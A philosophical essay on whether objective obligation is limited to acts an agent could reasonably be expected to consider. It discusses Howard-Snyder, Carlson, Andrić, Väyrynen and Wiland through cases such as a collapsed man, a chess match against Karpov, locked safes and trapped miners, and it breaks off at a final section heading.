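# Whether a person or an AI agent can be objectively obliged to do something it could not reasonably be expected to consider

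## The proposed limit on obligation and three ways to state it

In moral philosophy, an objective obligation is one that a person has in light of all the facts, including facts she does not know. Many philosophers hold that a person can be objectively obliged to do only what she is able to do. But at any moment she is able to do far more things than she could think about, and some of them would turn out better than anything she has in mind. This raises the question of whether she can be objectively obliged to do one of these things when it would be unreasonable to expect her to consider it. Philosophers have come close to this question in work on ability, deliberation and culpable ignorance, but they have no settled name for the view that she cannot.

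### A collapsed man and four options

Suppose a passer-by comes upon a man who has collapsed in the street. If she walks on, the outcome has a value of 0. If she phones for an ambulance, it has a value of 60, and if she also gives chest compressions until the ambulance arrives, 80. An obscure manoeuvre, a short series of presses and turns that any healthy adult could carry out, would restore the man completely and has a value of 100. Nobody present knows of it, and neither does the dispatcher on the phone. The values represent how good the actual consequences would be overall.

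All four acts are options for her. An option here is an act that the agent is able to perform at the time, whether or not she has thought of it. Some philosophers would object that her ignorance makes her unable to save the man in the fourth way. We will assume for now that she is able to, because her hands could make the movements and they would save him.

What the passer-by ought to do depends on which of two senses of "ought" is meant. Smith, in *The moral clout of reasonable beliefs*, defines objective obligatoriness as a status that an act has because of its actual circumstances and consequences. If Carl fires a gun and the shot kills Joe, Carl's act is objectively wrong even if he had no idea that it would hit anyone. Subjective obligatoriness depends on the agent's beliefs. In another of Smith's examples, Sharon has promised to buy something for her mother but cannot remember what.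 If she thinks milk is most likely, then buying milk is plausibly what she subjectively ought to do, whatever she actually promised. Similarly, the passer-by subjectively ought to give compressions, since given everything she believes, they are the man's best chance. But as philosophers usually understand the objective sense, she objectively ought to perform the manoeuvre.

The objective and subjective oughts are both useful notions. According to the blog post *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), the objective ought picks out the decision that an ideal observer would advise and hope for, while the subjective ought picks out the most sensible decision on the agent's evidence. Someone who departs from the subjective ought has gone wrong as an agent, but someone who departs only from the objective ought may have been unlucky in what she knew.

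A second distinction is between a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. *Accommodating Options* explains that a criterion of objective permissibility gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an act to be permissible in light of all the facts. The best-known criterion of this kind is objective consequentialism, on which the right act is the available one whose actual consequences are best. The act that meets the criterion can differ from the one a good decision procedure would select, so a consequentialist can consistently hold that the manoeuvre is the right act and that passers-by should follow the first-aid rules they were taught. Nobody thinks that a good decision procedure would have the passer-by consider every movement her hands could make. The dispute is over whether the criterion should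 take any account of her inability to do so.

The principle that "ought" implies "can" already limits objective obligation by what the agent can do. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, gives a careful version, on which an agent who has an objective obligation to do something at a given time also has, at that time, both the ability and the opportunity to do it. Ability means having the requisite skills, physical capacities and knowledge. Opportunity means being in a situation that lets her use them. A trained lifeguard with nobody in the water has the ability to rescue a swimmer but not the opportunity. Vranas states the principle for pro tanto obligations, which rest on some reason for acting and may be outweighed, whereas the obligations at issue in the passer-by's case are all-things-considered requirements.

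Vranas adds that an agent can be able to do something even when it would be unreasonable to expect her to do it, for instance because it would kill her. So his principle does not contain the limit proposed here, which concerns whether she can reasonably be expected to consider the act. A bystander at a burning house may think at once of running in, but that may still be too much to ask of her. The manoeuvre would demand almost nothing of the passer-by, and the only unreasonable expectation would be that she think of it.

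### The condition and its three readings

Under the proposed limit, called here the considerability condition, an act is objectively required only if it is reasonable to expect the agent to consider it.

This is only a necessary condition. It rules out a requirement to use the manoeuvre and leaves open what, if anything, is required in its place. To get an answer, one has to say how the condition combines with a ranking of acts by their consequences, and there are at least three ways to do it. Let A be the set of the agent's options at a given time. Let C be the subset of A that it is reasonable to expect her to consider, and let v(x) be the value of the consequences that option x would actually have. Leaving ties aside:

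- Filter reading: x is required if and only if x is in C and v(x) > v(y) for every other y in A.
- Menu reading: x is required if and only if x is in C and v(x) > v(y) for every other y in C.
- Floor reading: x, which may be any member of A, is permissible if and only if there is no y in C with v(y) > v(x).

The filter and menu readings speak of what is required, the floor reading of what is permissible. To compare them, take an act to be forbidden when doing it means not doing what is required, and take an act to be required when it is the only permissible one. In the street, A has four members and C has three, since only the manoeuvre drops out. The verdicts are these:

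| Option | Value | In C? | Objective consequentialism | Filter | Menu | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on | 0 | Yes | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Phone | 60 | Yes | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Phone and give compressions | 80 | Yes | Forbidden | Permissible | Required | Permissible |
| Use the manoeuvre | 100 | No | Required | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible |

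The filter reading implies that the passer-by may step over the man and go home. The best option is the manoeuvre, which fails the test of considerability, so nothing is required. If nothing is required, nothing is forbidden. Yet if the manoeuvre were not in the example, compressions would be her best option, and so required. It is hard to believe that a technique she has never heard of could cancel her plain duty to help.

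A defender might describe the options more coarsely, since, as the paper *What Are Our Options?* points out, which option is best depends on how broadly or narrowly one construes the options. If the passer-by has just two, helping and walking on, then helping is better and she can certainly be expected to consider it, so the filter reading requires it. But phoning is a way of helping, so she meets this requirement if she phones and does nothing more, even though she knows how to give compressions. If the options are described finely enough to fault her for that, they again include the manoeuvre, and the requirement disappears.

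On the menu reading, the passer-by must give compressions, which is what most people would say. But suppose that another passer-by, while trying to roll the man onto his side, happens to make exactly the right presses and turns, and he sits up. The menu reading counts her act as objectively wrong because it wasn't the best act on her menu, even though its consequences were better than those of any act she could have been expected to think of. If the manoeuvre had occurred to her before she acted, and she had seen some reason to try it, it would arguably have been reasonable to expect her to consider it. C would then have included the manoeuvre, and the menu reading would have required it of her. But this doesn't solve the problem for someone who performs the manoeuvre by luck, without thinking of it first.

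The floor reading avoids both results. Walking on is forbidden because phoning is better and she can be expected to consider it. Phoning alone is forbidden because compressions are better still, and she can be expected to consider those too. Compressions are permissible because the only better act, the manoeuvre, lies outside C. The manoeuvre is permissible because nothing is better. In effect, she must do something worth at least 80.

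This reading requires no single act of her, which may seem to weaken the claim that she must give compressions. But whenever C has a best member, the floor and filter readings agree about which single acts are required. Let m be that best member. The permissible acts are all those with a value of at least v(m), and m is always one of them. An act is therefore the only permissible one exactly when it is m and every other option in A is worse than m, which is the filter reading's test for a required act. The two readings disagree about what else is forbidden when the best option of all lies outside C. The filter reading then forbids nothing, while the floor reading still forbids every act worse than m. The floor reading also respects the considerability condition, because an act outside C can never be the only permissible one.

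All three readings agree with objective consequentialism when C includes the best option. If the passer-by had learned the manoeuvre in a class the week before, all three would require it.

### Limits that fix the options, facts that rank them

The agent's limits determine which options she can be expected to think of, and so which are in C, but the facts determine how those options rank. Suppose that, unknown to everyone, the man has a rare injury that makes compressions harmful, so that phoning and then compressing is worth 20 and phoning alone is still worth 60. She can be expected to consider both, so the floor is now 60 and giving compressions is objectively wrong, even though it is still the sensible thing to do on her evidence. The condition therefore does not turn the objective ought into the subjective one, since her ignorance can exclude an option from C but cannot change how it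 ranks.

That asymmetry needs a defence. An opponent will say that both kinds of ignorance are gaps in what she knows, so if the second doesn't affect what she is obliged to do, neither should the first. The best available reply is that an agent must have a set of alternatives before they can be ranked, and that the first gap concerns which alternatives are in the set while the second concerns how they rank.

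Stages of this kind already appear in work on feasibility. Southwood's *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* separates claims that fix the options for deliberation from claims that adjudicate between them. When someone recovering from a surfing accident wonders whether to surf again, the enjoyment and the danger are considerations that adjudicate. Her ability to surf again only makes the question worth asking and is no reason in favour of surfing. The considerability condition has a closely similar structure, but Southwood fixes the options by objective features of the act and leaves out the agent's beliefs. If people reasonably but wrongly believe that some trapped miners are dead, it would be irrational for them to deliberate about how to rescue the miners, yet on Southwood's account the rescue may still be a fitting thing to deliberate about. The considerability condition instead limits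 the options by what the agent could reasonably be expected to consider, which is the kind of limit Southwood's account excludes.

Scheall and Crutchfield defend a more closely related view in *The Priority of the Epistemic*. They use the term "epistemic burden" for everything a person does not yet know but would need to know to bring something about deliberately and without relying on luck. Acts with impossibly heavy burdens typically never appear among the options from which a person chooses. Climbing over a ten-foot wall was an option for the American athlete Bo Jackson, but it is not one for most people. Since a person must have options in order to have obligations, they argue, ignorance comes before morality in the order of explanation.

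But their menu is the one a person actually has. Her own estimate of what she knows and could learn sorts it before she is conscious of it. A passer-by so self-absorbed that helping never occurs to her has a very short menu. If that menu fixed her obligations, her self-absorption would release her from any obligation to help. The considerability condition includes the word "reasonable" to prevent this, so the word's meaning matters a good deal.

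### What "consider" and "reasonable to expect" mean

For this condition, considering an option means thinking about it in order to find reasons for and against it. A passing mental image of doing it does not count. A person can also consider an option without finding the reasons. The passer-by might wonder whether to press here and turn there, see no reason to do it, and go back to the compressions. She would have considered the best option without recognizing that it was best. The condition concerns only whether it was reasonable to expect her to consider it.

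Seidman (2020) argues in *Reasons Not to Consider Our Options* that an agent can have good reasons not to consider the option she has most reason to choose. This claim does not imply that she has any less reason to choose that option, so a philosopher can accept the claim and still reject the considerability condition.

"Reasonable to expect" is harder to interpret because it conflates several standards. The choice among them matters a lot on the floor reading, for example, because each standard can set the floor at a different level.

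An expectation may be a prediction or a demand. Suppose that observers who know the self-absorbed passer-by well would confidently predict that she won't even think of stopping. If expecting is predicting, then C contains only walking on, the floor is 0, and she does nothing wrong by walking past, so her bad character exempts her from helping. If expecting is demanding, other people may require her to think of the phone and the compressions whatever they predict, and the floor stays at 80. The condition is plausible only if expecting is demanding, though predictions may still be relevant, since if hardly anyone manages to think of something under pressure, that is some evidence that the demand is too high.

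Reading the expectation as a demand can lead to a regress. Considering is something people do, so the condition might apply to it too. The passer-by would then be required to consider compressions only if it were reasonable to expect her to consider whether to consider them, and so on without end. The regress starts only if "reasonable to expect" means "objectively required". A defender of the limit should deny that it does and treat the expectation as a standard of ordinary attention that does not itself have to meet the condition.

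The limit depends on whose capacities set the standard. A typical adult can be expected to think of compressions. A child of seven perhaps cannot, though she may well know how to phone, and a standard fitted to her lowers the floor to 60. For a retired doctor who once learned the manoeuvre and could recall it with a moment's thought, a standard fitted to the individual puts the floor at 100. The typical adult's standard leaves it at 80 and allows the doctor to give compressions instead of the better treatment, which seems too lenient. But a standard fitted to the individual in every respect, including inattention, would again exempt self-absorbed people. Some of the agent's features have to count and others not, and the phrase "reasonable to expect" is not enough to determine which.

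The floor also depends on the time at which we judge what a person can be expected to consider. A passer-by skipped a first-aid course her employer told her to attend, and she has never picked up the idea of chest compressions anywhere else. The floor is 60 if we judge her as she is now, since she can be expected to consider phoning, and 80 if we judge her as she would have been had she taken the course. Smith discusses the same choice for subjective obligation, using a case in which a gunman locks six academics and a doctoral candidate in a room. The gunman puts two handguns on the table, one loaded and one not, and gives the dissertation director, Linda, a minute to find out which is loaded. She must then fire one of them at the candidate, or he will shoot everybody. Linda is flustered and doesn't inspect the guns. When the minute is up, she picks the type she knows is slightly more likely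 to misfire, and it turns out to be the loaded one.

Some philosophers call Linda's choice subjectively wrong because they judge it by what she would have known if she had looked. Smith judges it by what Linda believed when she had to fire. She argues that people who have put themselves in a bad situation are still obliged to make the best of it, just as someone who foolishly took out a mortgage is still obliged to make the payments. Her argument is about which beliefs should guide a choice, so it does not directly settle which options belong in C, though it suggests treating the skipped course and whatever the passer-by does in the street as separate failures. But a defender of the condition who follows Smith here has to accept that a person can lower the minimum required of her by not preparing.

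Some apparent cases of poor preparation are cases of haste. In another of Smith's examples, a physician's assistant who is sure he remembers how to give a migraine drug injects it without reading the label, and the patient loses an arm. Reading the label was a better option available to him at that moment. Likewise, an agent in the street can ask the dispatcher what to do, and almost anybody can be expected to think of asking. If she does not ask, and asking would have told her of the better treatment in time, she cannot defend herself by saying that the treatment would never have occurred to her.

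### Who would accept the condition

The condition will appeal to people who think that an ought must be able to guide the person it applies to, and who already accept "ought implies can" for that reason. It also fits with work on bounded agents, which have limited time, memory and computing power. Epistemologists have debated a similar question about belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check all of a person's beliefs for consistency, and that some epistemologists take this as a reason to doubt that complete consistency is the right norm for human beings.

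Objective consequentialists will mostly resist the condition. They can say that the passer-by ought to have used the manoeuvre, that no sane person would blame her for not doing so, and that excusing her achieves everything the condition was meant to achieve. Others doubt that even ability limits every ought. Bradley (2024) argues that "ought implies can" is true of the deliberative ought and false of an ideal ought, and anyone who uses "objective ought" for the ideal one has little reason to add a stricter limit. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* raises a worry about incentives that applies to rightness in general. If less is required of people who are capable of less, then one way to be sure of acting rightly is to become incompetent, which no conscientious person would want. The considerability condition would add another way, since a person could also become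 less imaginative. But the post concludes only that acting rightly is the wrong thing to care about for its own sake, and a defender of the condition can agree.

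## A chess champion and a locked safe: acts an agent could perform but does not know to be best

Under the considerability condition, one kind of ignorance affects what a person objectively ought to do. Howard-Snyder (1997) gave ignorance a much larger role in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*. She argued that people mostly do not know which of their acts would have the best consequences, and so cannot produce them. Since "ought" implies "can", she concluded, they have no obligation to do so. If she is right, objective consequentialism is false, and adding a special rule about options nobody has thought of would not save it.

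### Howard-Snyder's argument

In her example, something important, such as someone else's career, depends on her winning a chess championship against Anatoly Karpov, the grandmaster and long-time world champion. She tries and loses. She could have made any legal move on every turn, and at least one series of moves open to her would have beaten him. Still, it is natural to say that she cannot beat Karpov. She thinks everyone is in a similar position when it comes to producing the best consequences, except that working out which choices would do that is even harder than working out how to beat a grandmaster.

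Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that "Ought" Implies "Can"?*, assumes that the consequences would have been best if and only if she had won. He sets out the argument like this:

1. According to objective consequentialism, a person ought to produce the best consequences in every possible situation.
2. In some possible situations, she cannot produce the best consequences.
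3. A person is morally obliged to do something only if she can do it.
4. So in some possible situations it is not true that she ought to produce the best consequences.
5. So objective consequentialism is false.

Philosophers who agree with Bradley that an ideal "ought" does not imply "can" could reject premise 3 for that sense of "ought". But most of the dispute has been about the first two premises.

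Premise 2 is surprising because the player is physically able to make the winning moves. Andrić explains it by pointing out that people do many things by doing other things. The player would produce the best consequences by beating Karpov, and she would beat Karpov by making certain moves, perhaps starting with the king's pawn. But she does not know that these moves would beat him, and this ignorance is supposed to leave her unable to beat him. Andrić calls this ignorance-induced inability.

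One could defend the step from ignorance to inability by appealing to intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something is knowing, of some way of doing it, that it is a way of doing it. The player doesn't know this of any way of beating Karpov, so she doesn't know how to beat him, and people ordinarily take not knowing how as a reason to say "can't". But intellectualism is contested, and it fits poorly with simple bodily movements, which nobody performs by doing something else.

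Howard-Snyder argues instead from responsibility. To say that someone ought to do something is to make her responsible for doing it, and she can be responsible only for what is up to her. An act is up to her only if choosing it would make it at least very likely that she performs it. This condition allows for some failures, since the tennis player Pete Sampras could serve an ace against most opponents even though he did not succeed every time he chose to. But beating Karpov is not up to the chess player, because choosing to beat him would hardly improve her chances.

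Howard-Snyder denies that a player who wins by a fluke was thereby able to win. The philosopher J. L. Austin, by contrast, held that a golfer who sinks a difficult putt shows that he was able to. Howard-Snyder cites a logic of ability developed by Mark Brown in which "she does it" does not entail "she can do it". In the same logic, being able to do one or other of two things does not entail being able to do either of them in particular. For example, anyone can draw a card that is red or black from a shuffled pack, but nobody can draw a red one at will without cheating. If an opponent still insists that lucky winners could win, Howard-Snyder is prepared to concede that objective consequentialism has about a one in a billion chance of being true.

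### Whether a person can open a safe by luck

Carlson (1999) attacks premise 2 in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism* with the example of a safe. You do not know the combination, which is 448-961-5237. But you can dial any ten-digit number, so you can dial this one, and doing so would open the safe. It seems, then, that you can open it. Andrić adds that you have only one try, so you cannot find the combination by trial and error.

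Carlson can say this while accepting that ability is connected to succeeding when one tries. Philosophers who think that dialling the number and opening the safe are one act under two descriptions can hold that a person is able to perform an act only if there is some description under which she would succeed if she tried. Those who think they are two acts can hold that she is able to perform one act only if she would do so by performing another act, one she would succeed at if she tried. The person at the safe meets both conditions.

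In her *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999), Howard-Snyder grants that she could have beaten Karpov in one sense of "can", but denies that this is the sense in "ought implies can". Andrić thinks her reply succeeds, because a theory of ability has to fit our ordinary judgments about what people can do, and Carlson's conditions are too generous. They imply that anyone who can type can write an article explaining how to cure AIDS, an example Andrić takes from Wiland.

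So premise 2 survives, at least for descriptions such as "beat Karpov" and "open the safe". But neither side denies that the person at the safe can dial the number. Likewise, the passer-by from the first section cannot cure the collapsed man in Howard-Snyder's sense, but she can make the presses and turns that would cure him. The considerability condition is about those movements, and her inability to cure him at will does not show that she is not obliged to make them.

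### Whether the theory requires the impossible

Carlson's second objection is to premise 1. The claim that you ought to produce the best consequences is ambiguous. It may mean that there is some act you ought to perform, and that this act has the property of producing the best consequences. Or it may mean that you ought to perform an act of the type "producing the best consequences". Carlson thinks that objective consequentialists are committed only to the first claim. You can dial 448-961-5237, and doing so has the property of producing the best consequences.

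Qizilbash (1999), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment*, also challenges premise 1, arguing that Howard-Snyder does not take seriously enough the option of reformulating the theory to apply only to actions people can perform. The change may be very small, since Andrić points out that Howard-Snyder's definition already mentions only actions "available" to the agent. But Qizilbash does not think the change saves the theory, because other considerations about what people can do, some of them from the philosopher James Griffin, are supposed to count against the reformulated version too. Qizilbash suggests that a theory insensitive to human weakness is unlikely to give a plausible criterion of right action for human beings.

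Andrić reports that Howard-Snyder answers Carlson with a dilemma. If the duty is to perform whichever act is best, the player cannot comply, because she does not know which act that is. If the duty is to make certain chess moves, objective consequentialism becomes a huge list of duties with nothing in common. One person has to move a pawn, another has to check her email, and a third has to take two steps to the left.

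Andrić accepts the second option and denies that it is a problem. The acts on the list are all obligatory for the same reason, which is that each has better consequences than any alternative. This is the criterion of rightness, not a further duty on the list. The chess player's only duty is to make the winning moves, and she can make them. If Andrić is right, premise 1 is false and the argument fails.

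It may still seem trivial that people can do what they ought to do, yet in one sense the chess player cannot, since she could not follow the instruction "do what you ought to do". Andrić replies that only one version of the claim is trivial. If she ought to make the winning moves, then she ought to make them, but it does not follow that she ought to make them under the description "what I ought to do". Consequentialists have independent reasons to deny that she ought to do so, since they do not think people should always act with that thought in mind. Andrić's reply seems right, because "ought implies can" requires that she be able to perform each act she is obliged to perform, and she is able to make each winning move.

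But this answers only Howard-Snyder's argument, which moves from not knowing how to do something to being unable to do it. Not knowing *which* act is required is a different problem, and Andrić thinks it is fatal to objective consequentialism. In a later book chapter, Andrić argues that the considerations behind "ought implies can", including guidance and fairness, count against the theory even though the principle itself does not.

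### A million combinations

In a note, Carlson mentions the further problem of finding out what the alternatives are, which Howard-Snyder does not discuss. The considerability condition is about this problem. A smaller safe illustrates how it differs from not knowing which alternative is best. The safe has three dials of 100 positions each, giving 1,000,000 combinations, and contains an antidote that would save someone's life. A woman has one try at opening it and does not know that the right combination is 27-64-81. Even with unlimited tries at ten seconds each, she would need about 116 days to go through every combination, which is too long to save the patient.

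She can consider 27-64-81 as easily as any other combination, but if she asks whether anything favours it, she will find no more reason to choose it than any of the other 999,999. So an option can be easy to consider even when the agent cannot tell that it is best.

It is less clear whether it is reasonable to *expect* her to consider 27-64-81. She could easily think of it, but nobody could fault her for missing that particular combination or expect her to consider them all. We can avoid this difficulty by reducing the number of combinations. Suppose she finds a card on which the owner has written 27-64-81 and 31-08-55, noting that one of them is right, and she considers both. Then 27-64-81 clearly meets the condition, and on the filter, menu and floor readings she objectively ought to dial it, even though she has no more reason to choose it than the other. The condition therefore does not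 exempt someone who has the right option in mind but cannot tell that it is right.

### Ten miners and a safe choice

A well-known case adds a third option that is certain to turn out fairly well. Floodwater is approaching ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers have no idea which, and they have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. All ten will live if they block the right one and die if they block the wrong one. If they block neither, the water will spread between the shafts and nine will live. In fact, the miners are in shaft A.

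| Option | Lives saved in fact | Expected lives saved on the rescuers' evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

It seems obvious that the rescuers should block neither shaft. But according to objective consequentialism they ought to block shaft A. They even know that blocking neither is objectively wrong, since they know that blocking one of the shafts would save everybody.

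Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, describes a case of Frank Jackson's with the same structure. A doctor has one pill that would greatly improve a patient's condition and two others. One of those two would cure the patient and the other would kill her, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The doctor may know that she subjectively ought to give the first pill and that she objectively ought not to. Philosophers often use cases like this to argue for perspectivism, the view that what a person ought to do depends on her epistemic position, and against objectivism, the view that it depends on all the facts.

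The considerability condition changes nothing here, because the rescuers have considered all three options. This makes A and C the same set, and all three readings require the rescuers to block shaft A. So the condition does not bring the objective ought closer to sensible conduct in the case where the two most obviously conflict, which will disappoint anyone who was attracted to it for that reason.

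### The parity objection

Under the condition, the passer-by has no obligation to use the manoeuvre because she does not know about it, but the rescuers are still obliged to block shaft A even though they do not know where the miners are. None of these people could have been expected to know better, and each could do the best thing only by luck. If ignorance of an option can cancel an obligation, why can't ignorance of the option's consequences do the same?

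The reply in the first section was that there must be a set of alternatives before anyone can rank them. That is true, but the acts the agent is physically able to perform already form a set, and the reply gives no reason to use a smaller one.

Scheall and Crutchfield's claim that what a person knows fixes her options does not fill the gap. They call what she would still have to learn in order to do something its "epistemic burden". The burden of opening the safe includes the combination, and the burden of saving all ten miners includes their location. If burdens like these remove options, then saving all ten was never an option for the rescuers, and ignorance of consequences cancels obligations after all. A defender could instead describe the rescuers' option as blocking shaft A, which takes no special knowledge. But neither does pressing here and turning there, so the manoeuvre would be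 an option too. The only difference left is that the rescuers have thought of blocking shaft A while the passer-by has not thought of the manoeuvre, and the case of the self-absorbed passer-by showed that what people actually think of is the wrong test.

A more promising reply is that the rescuers can decide to block shaft A, whereas the passer-by cannot decide to use the manoeuvre if it has never crossed her mind. Howard-Snyder ties ability to what would happen if the agent chose to act. A defender could add a second condition, so that an agent is obliged to do something only if she is in a position to choose it and would succeed if she did.

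This identifies a difference between the cases, but it has the same problem with self-absorbed people, who cannot choose to phone for help if phoning never occurs to them. To maintain that they are still obliged to phone, the defender has to count an act as open to them if they *should* have thought of it, and that is no longer a claim about what they can choose.

The difference can also become very small. Suppose someone tells the passer-by that some series of presses and turns would restore the man, but does not know which series. She is now like the woman at the safe without the card. She knows that one of the many things her hands can do would work, and she can think about any of them. It would be odd if this useless news obliged her to perform the manoeuvre. A defender can say that it does not, because nobody could expect her to consider that particular series. But nobody could expect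 the woman at the safe to consider 27-64-81 in particular either, and she has no obligation to dial it. She knows that it is one of the combinations, so what excuses her looks very much like ignorance of which option is best.

A third reply is that people who know they are ignorant of the consequences can look for evidence or choose a safe option, as the rescuers do when they block neither shaft. People who overlook an option don't know they are missing it, so they can't respond in these ways. This may explain why overlooking something is often easier to forgive. But although the rescuers *subjectively* ought to choose the safe option, they objectively ought not to, so the reply does not explain why the two kinds of ignorance should affect the objective ought differently.

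Howard-Snyder answers a similar objection from Andrew Cortens. If ignorance of consequences makes people unable to do what they ought, then ignorance of the correct moral theory should too, and people who don't know the theory would not be obliged to do what it requires. She replies that moral truths are usually easier to discover than philosophers suppose, and that ignorance caused by callousness or self-deception is no excuse. In the rare cases that remain, she accepts that there may be nothing the person ought to do, as when someone is physically incapacitated.

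Her remark about culpable ignorance would help a defender of the considerability condition handle the case of the self-absorbed passer-by. But she also says that earnestly trying to do the right thing almost always makes doing it more likely, and that ability requires only that trying would significantly increase the likelihood of success, not that success be very likely. Trying hard to produce the best consequences presumably makes producing them more likely too, so she needs to explain why that increase is too small to be significant.

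There are two simple ways to treat both kinds of ignorance alike. Perspectivists let both affect what a person ought to do, and objective consequentialists let neither. A defender of the considerability condition needs a reason to let only one kind matter, and the most obvious places to look are the two main rationales for limiting obligations.

### Guidance

One reason to think "can" requires more than physical ability and opportunity is that obligations should be able to guide people. Väyrynen, in *Ethical Theories and Moral Guidance* (2006), discusses a safe that contains the button for disarming a bomb, which will otherwise kill millions. If "can" means only physical ability and opportunity, then someone who does not know the combination ought to open the safe, since she is physically able to dial it. But a theory that implies this gives her no usable strategy for doing what she ought.

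We could build knowledge into "can" by requiring either that a person already knows how to do something or that she *could* know how. The first requirement too easily excuses people who are to blame for their ignorance. Väyrynen's example is that people with little experience of pets still ought to know not to dry a puppy in a microwave. The second requirement needs a standard for what she could know, which might be what the most capable human being could know, what a normal conscientious person could know, or what she can reasonably be expected to know in her circumstances. These standards give different obligations, and Väyrynen argues that the choice between them is partly a moral one, so none of them follows from the meaning of "ought". The same seems true of the considerability condition, so its defenders need a moral argument for it.

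They also need to explain why the criterion of rightness should change. Väyrynen points out that a theory can guide people indirectly, through simple rules that reliably lead them to the acts it counts as right. First-aid rules might do this in most emergencies. No ordinary rule will lead the passer-by to the manoeuvre. On Väyrynen's account, such a failure of guidance makes a theory worse, other things being equal, but it doesn't follow that the obligation doesn't exist.

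Some perspectivists make the stronger claim that if you ought to do something, you must be able to do it for the reasons why you ought to, and that you can do so only if those reasons are within your perspective. Way and Whiting, in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, reply that this confuses two kinds of ability. A tennis player on a plane, with her racket in the hold, has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to serve there and then. The argument depends on specific ability, and Way and Whiting think its proponents have not shown that "ought" implies a specific ability to act for the right reasons.

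General ability is easier to require, but requiring it does not support the considerability condition, which excuses the passer-by but not the rescuers. The rescuers have the general ability to block a shaft because people are in it. The passer-by has the general ability to do something because it will save a life, and she would exercise it if somebody told her about the manoeuvre. Requiring general ability therefore excuses neither of them. Requiring specific ability excuses both, because neither the rescuers nor the passer-by can act for the reason that makes their best option best.

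Fox's argument starts from a much weaker claim, that a normative theory can sometimes guide someone correctly. He argues that objectivism makes even this impossible, assuming that objectivism about what people ought to do implies objectivism about what they ought to *believe*. If the argument works, it also counts against the considerability condition, since the condition lets facts that the agent may have no way of knowing determine how the options rank.

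### Fairness

The other rationale is that it is unfair to demand what a person cannot deliberately do. In *'Ought', 'Can', and Fairness*, Van Someren Greve examines an argument of this kind by David Copp. Suppose a post office supervisor orders a mail carrier to make a soufflé for everyone in the building within five minutes, and the carrier does not know what a soufflé is. The order is unfair. Copp argues that morality cannot be unfair, so no one can be morally required to do what they are unable to do.

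Van Someren Greve objects that morality, unlike the supervisor, is not a person making a demand. People's expectations of one another can be fair or unfair, but it is doubtful that an act's being obligatory can be. Even if it can, an unfair obligation may still be an obligation. For example, Sally is a lifeguard who has made more than her share of rescues all summer because her two colleagues won't do any work. A child is now drowning, and her colleagues are again doing nothing. Sally has to rescue the child, even though it is unfair that the task falls to her.

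A defender of the considerability condition could reply that Sally knows what to do and can do it deliberately, so her case does not show that people can have obligations they could meet only by luck. The phrase "reasonable to expect" is already about what people may demand of one another. If having an obligation partly consists in being answerable to other people, the fairness of their demands could affect whether Sally has the obligation.

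Väyrynen also appeals to fairness in a way that might seem to favour the condition. An ethical theory should make a successful moral life possible for normal, conscientious people, and a life full of excused wrongdoing is not much of a success. Objective consequentialism implies that someone acts wrongly whenever she misses a better option, even if she could not be expected to consider it, so she may do wrong again and again. Under the floor reading, she avoids wrongdoing if she does at least as well as the best option she could be expected to consider.

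But the floor reading still counts the rescuers' sensible choice as wrong, as it would many others whenever the facts turned out badly. Demanding that they block shaft A seems just as unfair as demanding that the passer-by use the manoeuvre. Väyrynen's proposal avoids this problem because it asks theories to provide fair guidance without fitting the criterion of rightness to anyone's cognitive limits. To derive the considerability condition from fairness, a defender would have to show that holding people to options they could not be expected to consider is less fair than holding them to facts they could not be expected to discover.

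## Typing out a cure that nobody has discovered

Anyone at a keyboard has far more possible acts than the million combinations of the safe with the antidote. In *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism* (2005), Eric Wiland uses this number of options to argue against objective consequentialism. Earlier critics had objected that the theory makes even the best people act wrongly occasionally or regularly. Wiland argues that it makes people almost never act rightly. Whatever a person does, some other act open to her would almost certainly have better consequences, so the ratio of her right acts to her wrong ones is very close to zero.

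### A clerk with half an hour to spare

The title alludes to the old idea that monkeys hitting keys at random would eventually type something worth reading. A human typist will do for a reconstruction of the argument. Suppose a hospital clerk has half an hour before she goes home. She could play cards on her computer, or she could phone patients who have missed appointments, which would do some good. She could also type. Her keyboard has 50 character keys, counting the space bar, and a text of 3,000 characters takes her ten minutes at 300 characters a minute. Since each character can be any of the 50, the number of texts she could produce is

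50^3000 = 10^(3000 × log₁₀ 50) ≈ 10^5097.

She is physically able to type any one of them. Suppose that a page is enough to describe a compound that would cure a common fatal disease and explain how to make and test it. Nobody has discovered the compound, but its description is one of the texts. If she typed it and sent it to a research hospital, someone there would see that it was worth testing. Even if 10^1000 of the texts described the cure well enough, counting paraphrases and harmless typing errors, her chance of producing one of them by typing at random would be about one in 10^4097.

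Objective consequentialism implies that the clerk acts wrongly when she phones the patients, because typing the cure would have been better. It implies the same about nearly everyone at nearly every moment. Even if this disease has no cure that fits on a page, plenty of other useful truths do. And someone who typed the cure by a miracle could probably have typed a page that also described a cure for something else.

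The argument needs the texts to differ in their consequences, with a few having extremely good ones. The number of texts alone is not enough, because if all of them had equally good consequences, every one would be right. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, plain consequentialism counts any act tied for best as right. In *The Impossibility of Maximizing Good Consequences*, Crocker gives a reason to expect the consequences to vary this much. Crocker once gave a lecture on ethics instead of entering the winning number in an online lottery and giving the money to charity, although Crocker could have typed the right digits. Because small differences in what people do can have very large effects later on, some of the alternatives to almost any act are likely to turn out enormously better than it. The gap grows over longer periods, since Crocker could have won the lottery in the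 hour before class, still given the lecture, and then won at roulette that evening.

### Absurd, or only odd to say

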